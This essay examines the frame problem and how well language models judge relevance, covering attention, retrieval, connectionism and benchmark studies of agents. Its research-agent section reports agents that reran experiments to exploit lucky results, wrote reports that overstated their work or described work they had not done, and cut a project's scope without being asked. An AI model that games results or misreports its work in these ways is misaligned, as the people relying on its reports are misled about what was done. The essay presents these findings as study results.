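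wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ

The dot product q · kⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors, and d is the number of entries in each. Suppose d is 4 and the current token is "spoon", in a question about where the spoon is, with the query (2, 1, 0, 1). With only three earlier words to consider, the calculation might look like this:

| Earlier word | Key | q · k | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
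|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (3, 1, 0, 1) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.867 |
| sink | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.117 |
| blue | (0, 1, 3, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.016 |

The output is mostly information about the cup. Real models use vectors with about a hundred entries, and each layer has many attention "heads" that do this in parallel with different queries and keys.

Even "blue" gets a score and a weight slightly above zero, so the network, like Dennett's R2D1, processes irrelevant items too. But R2D1 had to derive each consequence by logic before it could ignore it. A dot product takes a few multiplications and additions, and a chip can compute an enormous number of dot products at once.

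Chow's point about R2D1, that judging relevance already means drawing conclusions, applies less strongly to attention, which does very little with each item before scoring it. The scores are useful because training adjusted the weights that produce the queries and keys, favouring changes that improved predictions, such as those that gave "cup" a high score in sentences like this one. So attention is a heuristic that relies on good judgement acquired in training.

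### The cost of a million tokens

Each comparison takes little computation, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. In a text of n tokens, an attention head compares each token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which makes about n²/2 comparisons, or 500 billion for a million tokens.

With 128 entries per vector, computing the score takes about 256 arithmetic operations, and mixing in the value takes another 256. One head therefore needs about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads, which together need about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 22 minutes for attention alone. A text of a thousand tokens is a thousandth as long and needs about a millionth of the operations, so the same chip would process its attention in about a thousandth of a second.

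Contexts have grown anyway. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) cites a window of 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and ten million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. At ten million tokens, full attention would take our imaginary chip a day and a half. Developers can use more chips, but they also look for ways to compare fewer pairs.

One approach is sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to the tokens shortly before it. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a million-token text has about 4 billion pairs to compare, roughly 120 times fewer than if each token attended to every earlier one. Mistral alternated windows of different sizes between layers in its Ministral 8B model. Text outside the window can still have an effect if the layers pass information along from window to window, but the designer has decided in advance that nearby text usually matters more.

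The Chinese lab DeepSeek let training make more of that decision. In its 2025 model V3.2-Exp, a small extra network gives every earlier token a rough score, and full attention then applies only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The other tokens have no influence. This brings the model closer to R2D1's design, because a rough judgement of relevance, which still covers everything, comes before the careful one.

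### Choosing what goes into the context

Most of what an AI system could use, such as a company's records or the whole web, doesn't fit into its context, so something has to select from it. In a common form of retrieval, a program divides the documents into passages beforehand and computes a vector for each. When a request comes in, the program computes a vector for it too and puts the ten or twenty passages with the most similar vectors into the context. An index makes the search fast even with billions of passages.

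As with bananas and mandolins, though, someone has to think of what to search for. In Chow's beer example, a question about whether there is beer in a friend's fridge has little in common with a report of a football match, so a search for similar passages will probably miss the report. An agent can do better by searching repeatedly. It might find a message in which the friend mentions drinking too much after every win, and then look up the result. But it has to recognize that the message is a reason to search again, which is the kind of judgement the first search was supposed to provide.

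Agents that work for hours have the opposite problem, because their own notes and results fill up the context. They then have to summarize or delete earlier material, which requires guessing what will matter later. If a tea-making agent reduces an hour of work to "put the cup in the sink", it no longer has a record of the spoon, and attention can't recover information that has left the context. This selection has become a specialty, and *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists more than 460 references.

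Even text that makes it into the context may have little effect if it falls in the middle. In *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), Sripada, who teaches philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, told Sean Carroll that language models make more use of the beginning and end of their context than of the middle, as people do when they try to remember a list of words.

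The computational problem has therefore changed form. A learning system uses a lot of computation to compare unrelated items, though none to prove that the walls keep their colour. Every method of reducing that computation again requires a decision about what to leave out. This decision is unnecessary for short texts, which is one reason models can seem to have escaped the problem completely.

### Relevance from prediction

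That leaves the epistemological problem of how to tell what is relevant. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the frame problem as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might turn out to matter, and uses a language model's possible answers as an example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles. A model that writes one token at a time scores 100,000 candidates at each of 100 steps, or ten million in all. It never examines the other answers, and what it writes is usually relevant.

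Sripada's explanation is that prediction is a very powerful training signal. A user who tells a model they want to go to Tasmania may not mention flights or luggage, but the model has already learned what steps such a trip involves by predicting what people write about similar trips. On this view, a model needs no separate theory of relevance, because training gives a large influence to whatever helps predict human text, and that text is full of examples of people picking out what matters.

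The way transformers represent words also helps against Dreyfus's regress of contexts, which Wheeler blamed on context-neutral stored items. In a transformer, the word "invitation" starts with the same vector whether a colleague is inviting someone or wants advice on a draft. Attention then mixes in information from the surrounding text, layer after layer, until the vector fits the case. The model doesn't identify the context in a separate step and then look up what matters in it. Grindrod's *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* derives a general theory of how context and meaning are related from the way transformers work.

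This is close to the proposal in *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* that the mind creates its representations afresh. A transformer does roughly that, if we count its weights as long-term memory and its context as working memory and outside input.

### The dispute over connectionism

Philosophers had a version of this debate decades before language models. Some thought that connectionism, the study of the mind through neural networks, seemed to deal with the frame problem easily, because a network's connections affect the processing of each input directly and it does not have to search through its knowledge. *Cognitive science and folk psychology* (Haselager, 1997) examined the problem on both sides, using Fodor to represent the classical view and the philosopher Paul Churchland to represent connectionism.

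Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, considered whether networks could use "intrinsic" representations, which have the structure of what they represent built in. In a scale model, for example, pulling a toy wagon also moves the toy bomb on it, without anyone having to infer that it will. Connectionist networks use distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern across many units, and these looked promising as intrinsic representations. But Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that they could hold large amounts of complicated, structured information, or that the small networks of the time would scale up. They concluded that the frame problem was no less serious for connectionism than for classical cognitive science. Billing (2011), in *Achilles’ heel of cognitive science*, concluded more mildly that the problem applies to many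 connectionist models "to some extent".

The doubt about scale has not held up, though it was reasonable in 1998. Language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and they handle long and complicated texts. Researchers have also found some of the mechanisms. Millière and Buckner describe how models attach a kind of label to each person or object in a text and the same label to its attributes, which lets them track which attributes belong to which person or object. Researchers still disagree about how systematic these abilities are. In tests with artificial languages, transformers recombined familiar words almost perfectly but mostly failed with sentence structures missing from their training data. More recent work attributes much of that failure to quirks of the tests.

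In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, Samuels concludes that some problems of relevance are hard research questions for any account of cognition. That conclusion has held up better, and it also applies to connectionist accounts. We can now build networks that often find what is relevant, but we can't yet fully explain how they do it. A system that works would be enough for AGI, even without a full explanation.

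### Is it only familiarity?

The most common objection to learned relevance is that it works only in situations the training data cover. Millière and Buckner explain this in statistical terms. A model interpolates when a new case is similar enough to its training examples, and extrapolates when the examples offer little or no support. Sceptics say that language models interpolate well but extrapolate unreliably. If they are right, training would solve the frame problem within contexts but not between them, to use Wheeler's distinction.

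Some of the evidence supports the sceptics. Millière and Buckner cite cases where a model's performance collapses after small changes to a familiar puzzle, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The model responds to the irrelevant resemblance to the old puzzle and not to the relevant change. In another study, models had a general mechanism for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but their knowledge of the world could override it when the conclusion was false. This can happen because the process is unencapsulated, meaning that anything the model knows can affect the answer, including knowledge irrelevant to validity. People make the same mistake, accepting invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion.

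Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, makes the strongest claim, that no increase in scale will turn current neural networks into AGI. Bui calls them "static function approximators" that cannot restructure themselves. A deployed model's weights are usually fixed, but attention computes new connections between items for every text, so the same weights can process two situations very differently. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model does this well enough in an unfamiliar situation, because the answer doesn't follow from its weights being fixed.

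There is also evidence that models can go beyond their examples. Models trained only on sentences where the subject and verb are next to each other still made the verb agree with the subject when many words separated the two. This is a modest step, but it shows that "unlike the training data" is too crude a description of where learning fails, since a new case can look different from the old ones and still follow the same rule. The objection needs a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded.

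### Who does the framing?

Herbert Roitblat objects instead to how much generative models depend on people. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) lists 17 things that people contribute to a generative model, including the training data, the types of layers, the context size, the training task, the selection of problems and the prompt. The machine only adjusts its parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt" and compares the model to a runner who drives to within a few feet of the finish line and then walks across.

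Roitblat's best example is a set of visual puzzles called Bongard problems. Each shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to name a feature that all the drawings in one group have and those in the other lack. The feature could be anything about the drawings, so the main difficulty is finding out what matters. A developer named Kharagorgiev got a neural network to do fairly well at a version of the task. But he first trained it on a million images made from 24 basic kinds of shape, and then had it choose which of two drawings belonged with a group. Roitblat says that most of the intelligence was Kharagorgiev's, which seems right for this system.

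Prompts can serve a similar purpose. Roitblat discusses a medical study that compared the diagnoses of a language model working alone with those of doctors, some of whom could use the model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining their own prompt, while the doctors with access to the model had a few minutes to write theirs. In his view, the study measured the difference between the prompts.

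As an account of machines in general, the argument is weaker. The list combines things that frame a particular situation, such as the prompt, with things that make the system a learner, such as its layers. People didn't design their own brains either, and nobody concludes that evolution thinks for them. The phrase "parameter adjustment" also doesn't describe what the machine can eventually do. Millière and Buckner call a closely related mistake the "redescription fallacy", which means confusing the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system.

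Roitblat also predicted that current models could not solve "insight" problems that have no known answer. Such problems become easy once someone finds the right way of looking at them. For example, dominoes cannot exactly cover a checkerboard with two opposite corners missing. Someone could try arrangements for ages before noticing that each domino covers one red and one black square, while the missing corners are the same colour. The prediction now looks wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *Trained Agentic Context Management* lists the solution among its references. Roitblat could reply that mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly.

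A narrower point remains about who chooses the task and the context. As long as a person picks the files and writes the request, success is partly that person's achievement. This arrangement is changing, however, because models now divide complex tasks into parts and delegate them to other agents, as Sripada told Carroll. A model that delegates a task has to select the information the other agent needs.

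### How to tell the positions apart

The three positions lead to different predictions if the test separates familiarity from human framing. Suppose an agent has to plan a delivery by lorry, and one of 100,000 company documents mentions a low bridge on the route, but nobody mentions bridges in the request. If people do the essential framing, the agent should usually miss the document, even though lorries and bridges are thoroughly familiar to it. On the other two positions, the agent should usually find it.

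To tell those two apart, the experimenters would need a setting where the training data offer little help. They could build a simulated factory with odd rules, where, for example, ringing a bell in one building empties a tank in another, and let the agent discover this while doing other jobs. Later they would give it a task in which someone is about to ring the bell and the tank has to stay full. If learning has dissolved the problem, the agent should make the connection about as often as a person with the same experience. If learning has solved it only for familiar situations, the agent should do about as well as the person with the lorry but much worse with the bell.

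Both tests need a control in which the experimenters put the crucial fact at the top of the request. An agent that still fails has trouble with reasoning rather than with finding what is relevant. A written question about the frame problem, like those in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), is closer to this control than to either test, because its author has already chosen what to include.

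Roitblat would add that a correct answer doesn't reveal how the system got it. The agent might avoid the bridge by luck, or because most lorry routes in its training data avoid that road. Researchers could investigate this with the method used on Othello-GPT. They could find the internal activity that encodes the bridge's height, change it to encode six metres instead of three, and check whether the agent now sends the lorry under the bridge.

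## What do experiments show about how well AI models judge relevance?

In the lorry and bell tests, a model would have to find an important fact that nobody had pointed out. Existing experiments range from lists of ten facts that a model only has to sort to research projects where it has days to find out what matters. The best models sort facts well and learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, but they still make poor decisions about what matters in a long project.

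### A route to the library

Language models are trained on text that includes Dennett's story about the robots and the bomb and decades of discussion of it, so a good answer to a question about the story may come from memory. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, by the independent researcher Shoko Oka, avoids this problem by using a new scenario. The model acts as a city guide and receives ten facts, including a car broken down in the street, flashing windows in a distant building, an apartment block that could collapse at any moment, train delays, and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to suggest a route and say which facts affect it. Then the path near a café closes, and the visitor also asks to take a train to a museum after the library.

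This follow-up is the better part of the test because the model has to reconsider a fact it may have just dismissed. Train delays do not matter for a trip to the library until the trip includes a train.

Thirteen models, counting two versions of one model separately, each answered five times. GPT-4o scored the answers, giving up to ten points for each of six qualities, such as picking out the relevant information, adapting to new facts and explaining the choice clearly. Out of 60 points, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Six of the small open models averaged 10 or less.

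GPT-4o marked its own answers as well as the other models', though Oka hid the models' names and GPT-4o gave o3 higher marks than itself. The scores for Microsoft's Phi 3 are a more worrying sign that the marks are unreliable. Oka ran Phi 3 both normally and in a compressed version, and described the content of the answers as superficially identical, but the normal version got 28 points and the compressed one got 19. If the answers really were that similar, most of the nine-point gap came from the marking.

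The scenario also doesn't include the locations of the library, the café or the unstable building, so no route is right or wrong, and GPT-4o could only judge whether an answer sounded sensible. The high scores are decent evidence that the leading models of early 2025 could separate relevant facts, such as a road closure, from irrelevant ones, such as a flower, when given a short list. R2D1 had a harder job because it had to deal with thousands of consequences that nobody had listed.

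### What changes and what stays the same

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on the original subject, reasoning about actions. The test has six kinds of question about sequences of up to 19 actions in eight domains. Some questions are about a single fluent, the whole state, the effects of an action, or whether an action is possible. Others involve numbers or combine several kinds. A question about the whole state tests non-effects as well as effects, because a correct answer has to include everything the actions left unchanged. The benchmark also includes ramification constraints to test indirect effects, such as the spoon moving with the cup.

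The 2024 models averaged 33 percent on the numerical questions and 51 percent on the combined ones. Those scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, which can track long series of moves in games whose rules they had to discover.

Editing a fact in a trained model raises a similar problem. An editing method changes some of the network's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question. If a developer edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy, but it should not change the tower's height or move the Louvre. Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test of this called RippleEdits, which they describe in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They found that prominent editing methods often failed to carry an edit through to related facts. Stating the new fact in the model's context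 worked better. The test makes one edit at a time and covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences, all within two steps of the edited fact.

Edits can also change facts that should have stayed the same. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces these side effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations. If the network represents two facts in similar ways, changing one can disturb the other, even if people see no connection between them. Later researchers have tried to control how an edit spreads. ChainEdit uses logical rules to carry an edit to the facts that depend on it, much as the logicians used causal laws to deal with indirect effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) presents another method, so researchers evidently don't consider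 the problem solved.

These failures are weak evidence of how well a model judges relevance in normal use. Training never prepared the network for direct changes to its weights, and a surgeon who altered one memory in a person's brain would probably leave it inconsistent with the others too. But the problem could matter for AGI, because a system that stored its long-term memories in its weights would have to make many such changes every day without damaging its existing knowledge.

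### Irrelevant sentences

A simpler way to test relevance is to add irrelevant information to a problem a model can already solve. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues created a test called GSM-IC by adding one irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about another person's age, to primary-school arithmetic problems. Of the problems the models had originally solved, they could consistently solve fewer than one in five across all the kinds of added sentence. Telling the models to feel free to ignore irrelevant information improved the results, which suggests that they had some ability to recognize it but did not use it unprompted.

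In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models with more tempting distractions, in a benchmark called GSM-NoOp. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Adding irrelevant details like this reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent. Schoolbook exercises rarely contain a number the pupil doesn't need, so a model trained on them is likely to learn to use every number, which works on those exercises but not on GSM-NoOp.

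In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning sometimes made models' answers worse. In one question, someone has an apple and an orange, there is a 61 percent probability that they are of particular varieties, and the model must say how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but Claude models became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted, but were more likely to apply a familiar solution when a question merely looked like a famous puzzle. When predicting students' grades, some models that reasoned for longer gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to plausible but weaker predictors such as sleep. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

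Also in 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that a reasoning model could become more than twice as likely to get a maths problem wrong when they added the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Once a model starts to reason about the cats, what it writes about them also becomes part of the context.

Newer models still have this weakness to some extent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that models have reached top scores on much more technical tests but not on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. They connect this with a general failure to question the premise of a request.

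### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes further, because the system has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing. In spring 2026, when the test was new, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 percent, as the blogger ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Within months, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

The number of moves Astra needed is more informative than its score, because a player who can't tell which features of a game matter wastes moves testing them one at a time. The test's makers had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of moves for each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer moves than the median on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after machines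 could finish the games.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. One note records the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player is facing, and that the player is carrying nothing. This is a short list of fluents, as in the situation calculus, but a learning system, rather than a programmer, made the choice that Fodor complained about, and made it for games it had never seen.

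Astra's results also depend heavily on what the surrounding software lets it keep. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the information it selects for its notes. The other set-up uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
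| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games after a similar change. Part of the gap probably reflects how hard it is to judge what will matter later, since a note that omits the crucial rule is useless ten moves on. But brief notes may also hold less than the full record of the model's reasoning, however well the model chooses them, and the scores alone don't separate the two explanations. In the standard set-up, Astra mostly did better when it reasoned for longer, the reverse of what happened with the apple and the orange.

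ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to the bell test, because a player learns odd rules by experience and has to use them later. It leaves out the difficulty in Chow's example of the beer and the football match, where the important fact belongs to a different subject, because everything that matters in these games is in the game. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, and ARC Prize itself says the test doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

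### Research projects

To test judgement over several days, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's result as if it were a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented chips for experiments.

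The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, handled all the engineering, including repairs to their rented machines, and run hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no method of the kind it wanted could work, although it had about 110 hours left before the original deadline. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

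Both agents got Hamlet's problem wrong by stopping too early. Sperber and Wilson expected any mind that follows the most rewarding line of thought to abandon some promising ideas too soon. A good researcher partly makes up for this by returning to abandoned ideas, but neither agent did so on a large scale.

The agents also had AI reviewers, whose reports contained many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the fatal ones, such as the use of hand-picked examples, came in long lists with trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed better data. This is about as direct a failure to judge importance as one could ask for, because the information was already in front of them. (Kirgis's co-authors do not all describe it this way. Some see a lack of creativity, and others a tendency to get locked into a view.)

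Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this could have influenced how they conducted the study. A software fault also reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, losing some context each time, but the two papers were about equally bad. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the data-table project with different software, nearly all the failures recurred, though it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, whereas the first two agents had spent less than half of theirs.

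The research group Epoch AI set a more measurable goal, which was to invent a new way to train a model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch accounted for its slower training. Fable 5's made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to benefit from lucky results, and their write-ups made the work look better than it was.

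The training data of two newer models probably included a description of the human method. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5.1 had therefore picked out the right idea from everything it knew, but gave too much weight to a few bad results. Epoch used only one human method, and a different one could produce quite different percentages.

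*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more projects. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed what each would have to achieve. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every project. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the check for honest reporting, mostly because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that conflicted with its records. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, more than any other agent, but it also judged the papers.

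The totals are weaker evidence about relevance than they appear. The agents received every condition in advance, so they did not have to work out what the scientists cared about, and a paper failed if it missed a single condition. But in about half the projects, the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question. Lee and colleagues also saw agents check their own work too leniently, fail to backtrack, and reduce the project's scope without being asked. Kirgis and colleagues found much the same.

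Results on ordinary office work are less bleak. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, in which the model has to gather the context itself. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. Hong (2026) then tested the two newest models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tasks resemble the lorry test more than the others do, because the model isn't given the relevant facts. However, the overall scores don't separate points lost for missing a fact from points lost for other faults, such as a badly designed chart.

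### A proof that drew on a distant field

Fodor argued, using examples from science, that computation could not explain how people find connections between distant fields. Mathematical discoveries in 2026 tested this claim. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946.

The conjecture is about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and an ordinary square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by using longer distances on the grid and then shrinking it. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting both orders and all the signs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1 and gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers with more such sums give more pairs but require a larger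 grid, so the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More exactly, for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough.

The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. According to The Decoder, this is a gain of roughly one percent each time the number of points doubles, a steady gain that the conjecture ruled out.

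Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which makes it possible to check where the ideas came from. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Different choices of one factor from each give 4 + 7i and 8 − i, and so the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of squares.
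2. To get more choices, Erdős's method needs more primes that factor like this, which makes the distances longer. The new proof instead replaces the number system with larger ones, called number fields, whose size or "degree" can grow without limit. In suitable fields, a single prime such as 101 splits into as many factors as the degree, so the number of choices grows exponentially.
3. Other quantities that grow with the field could cancel this gain. A theory by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich provides an endless tower of fields in which they stay under control.
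4. The numbers in each field form a grid in many dimensions. Projecting a suitable part of it onto the plane gives the points.

Almost everything after the first step comes from algebraic number theory, so the proof drew on another field. The model's reasoning shows how it got there. The best arrangements can in principle use only algebraic numbers, but these may have enormous degree. The model raised the possibility that this was not just a nuisance but "a source of possible counterexamples", and then wrote that "Number fields deserve a closer look."

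The other field was closer than this may suggest. Erdős's grid already uses the simplest case of the same construction. Noga Alon had remarked that problems of this kind are closely connected to number theory, and other mathematicians had used similar towers of fields to pack spheres and design codes. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree of the fields as a new ingredient. They also say that most experts probably believed the conjecture, so few had much reason to look for a counterexample. The connection still surprised specialists in both fields, which makes it about as unexpected as the connections in Fodor's examples from the history of science.

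The proof is strong evidence that a computational process can find such a connection without working through everything it knows. The model's written reasoning goes from geometry to number fields in a few sentences. Most of the selection happened inside the network, where nobody has traced it, but a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token and has no step in which it reviews all its beliefs. Fodor could reply that a neural network isn't the kind of computation he meant. That would protect his view of classical AI, but the view would then be irrelevant to the machines people are now building.

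We can't tell from one success how often models find such connections. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and this is the one it announced. The evaluation group METR adds, in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), that a generic prompt can hide the human expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. In Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model, but people still decided that the hypothesis was worth attempting. However, no one told OpenAI's model to look at number fields, and the proof depended on that judgment of relevance.

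In mathematics, a model can also recover easily from a wrong guess about relevance. If an idea from another field doesn't help, the proof fails at a definite step, and the model can try something else. The agent studying personas had no signal that clear. Its own AI reviewer objected that the agent had hand-picked the traits it measured, but a paper can go ahead despite an objection like that, and the agent submitted it anyway.

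## What is the steering problem?

The research agents misjudged which experiments and objections were important. The steering problem sets that kind of failure aside by assuming the machine already has human-level abilities. Christiano asks in *The steering problem* whether we can use "black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities" to write a program "that is as useful as a well-motivated human" with the same abilities.

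Unlike predicting well or planning well, being as useful as possible has no exact definition. Christiano therefore spends much of the document making the terms in his question precise enough to work with.

### Hugh and the black boxes

A black box is a component that a programmer can use without knowing how it works inside. The programmer knows only what goes in, what comes out, and how good the output is guaranteed to be. Real AI systems have messy, overlapping abilities and no such guarantees, but Christiano used this simplification because he wanted to study the problem precisely before anyone had built human-level systems.

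To set the standard, he imagines a particular person called Hugh. A box is "Hugh-level" if it does one kind of task as well as Hugh would:

- A question-answerer receives a statement, such as that a third party will win the next US presidential election, and returns a probability. It is Hugh-level if its judgements are never predictably worse than Hugh's.
- An online learner receives a series of labelled examples and guesses the label of the next one. It is Hugh-level if its guesses are on average at least as good as Hugh's would be after the same examples.
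- A reinforcement learner acts in an environment that gives it rewards from time to time, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. It is Hugh-level if, whatever has happened so far, its expected performance from then on is as good as Hugh's.

The word "predictably" allows for bad luck. A question-answerer may wrongly predict an election that Hugh would have predicted correctly, as long as nobody could have identified in advance a type of question on which Hugh would do better. Hugh also has a computer, so he can display raw camera data as a picture.

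None of these boxes has helping the user as its goal. The reinforcement learner pursues whatever reward the programmer connects to it, and the question-answerer only answers questions. The programmer has to use them to build a program that does what Hugh would do if he wanted the user's project to go well.

### What it takes to replace Hugh

Christiano defines usefulness by substitution. Let H be a black box that simulates Hugh or puts the caller in touch with Hugh working remotely. A program P is as useful as Hugh for a goal X if anyone with a project that uses H to achieve X can efficiently convert it into one that uses P to achieve X. The new project should not take much longer, cost much more, need much more human labour or have significant extra side effects. P is as useful as Hugh overall if it passes this test for the tasks people care about most.

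Suppose a publisher uses 40 copies of H to translate textbooks, and an editor checks one page in a hundred. If P makes so many odd mistakes that the editor has to check every page, P is less useful than Hugh for this purpose, even if the finished books are just as good.

The definition refers to every project because a way of achieving X with P could exist without the user ever finding it. Under Christiano's definition, anyone who has worked out how to do something with Hugh's help can also do it with P. Computer scientists often compare two tools this way, by showing how to convert any use of one into a use of the other.

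Christiano offers two readings of "well-motivated". The simpler one avoids defining motivation and requires P to be as useful as Hugh, whoever Hugh is, provided the boxes are as capable as he is. If Hugh is lazy or hostile, H is not much use and P can easily match it. If he is devoted to the user's project, P has to be as useful as he would be, so the most helpful possible Hugh sets the standard. Under the other reading, which relies on our ordinary understanding of the term, Hugh is "motivated to help the user's project succeed".

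Better boxes should produce a better program, even when the boxes' abilities far exceed any human's. Hugh can't be the standard for such a program, because no human has those abilities. Christiano instead asks for a program that works towards its owner's interests and is nearly as effective as the best goal-directed system anyone could build from the same boxes.

Christiano expects the problem to become harder if the boxes provide lower-level abilities, such as perception and intuition, instead of finished skills. A box might, for instance, learn only as well as a person who spends half a second on each example. Human brains consist of low-level functions like these, and it would be very hard to work out people's goals by looking at their brains. People may also pursue their own agenda when given a task that does not serve their goals. A machine built from similar parts might be just as unpredictable.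 This version is closer to present-day neural networks than boxes with finished skills are, and Christiano left it as a later step.

### Running a conference

Organizers who want an AI to run an academic conference have the same options as the tea robot's designer. If they try to specify what makes a conference good, they might list attendance, cost and the quality of the papers, but forget to mention that two of the speakers no longer talk to each other and should not share a panel.

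An AI that imitates people who have run successful conferences can at best equal them. Christiano expects it to do worse in practice unless someone conveys which features of their work matter and why. Without that information, the AI has no reason to copy the choice of speakers more carefully than the colour of the badges.

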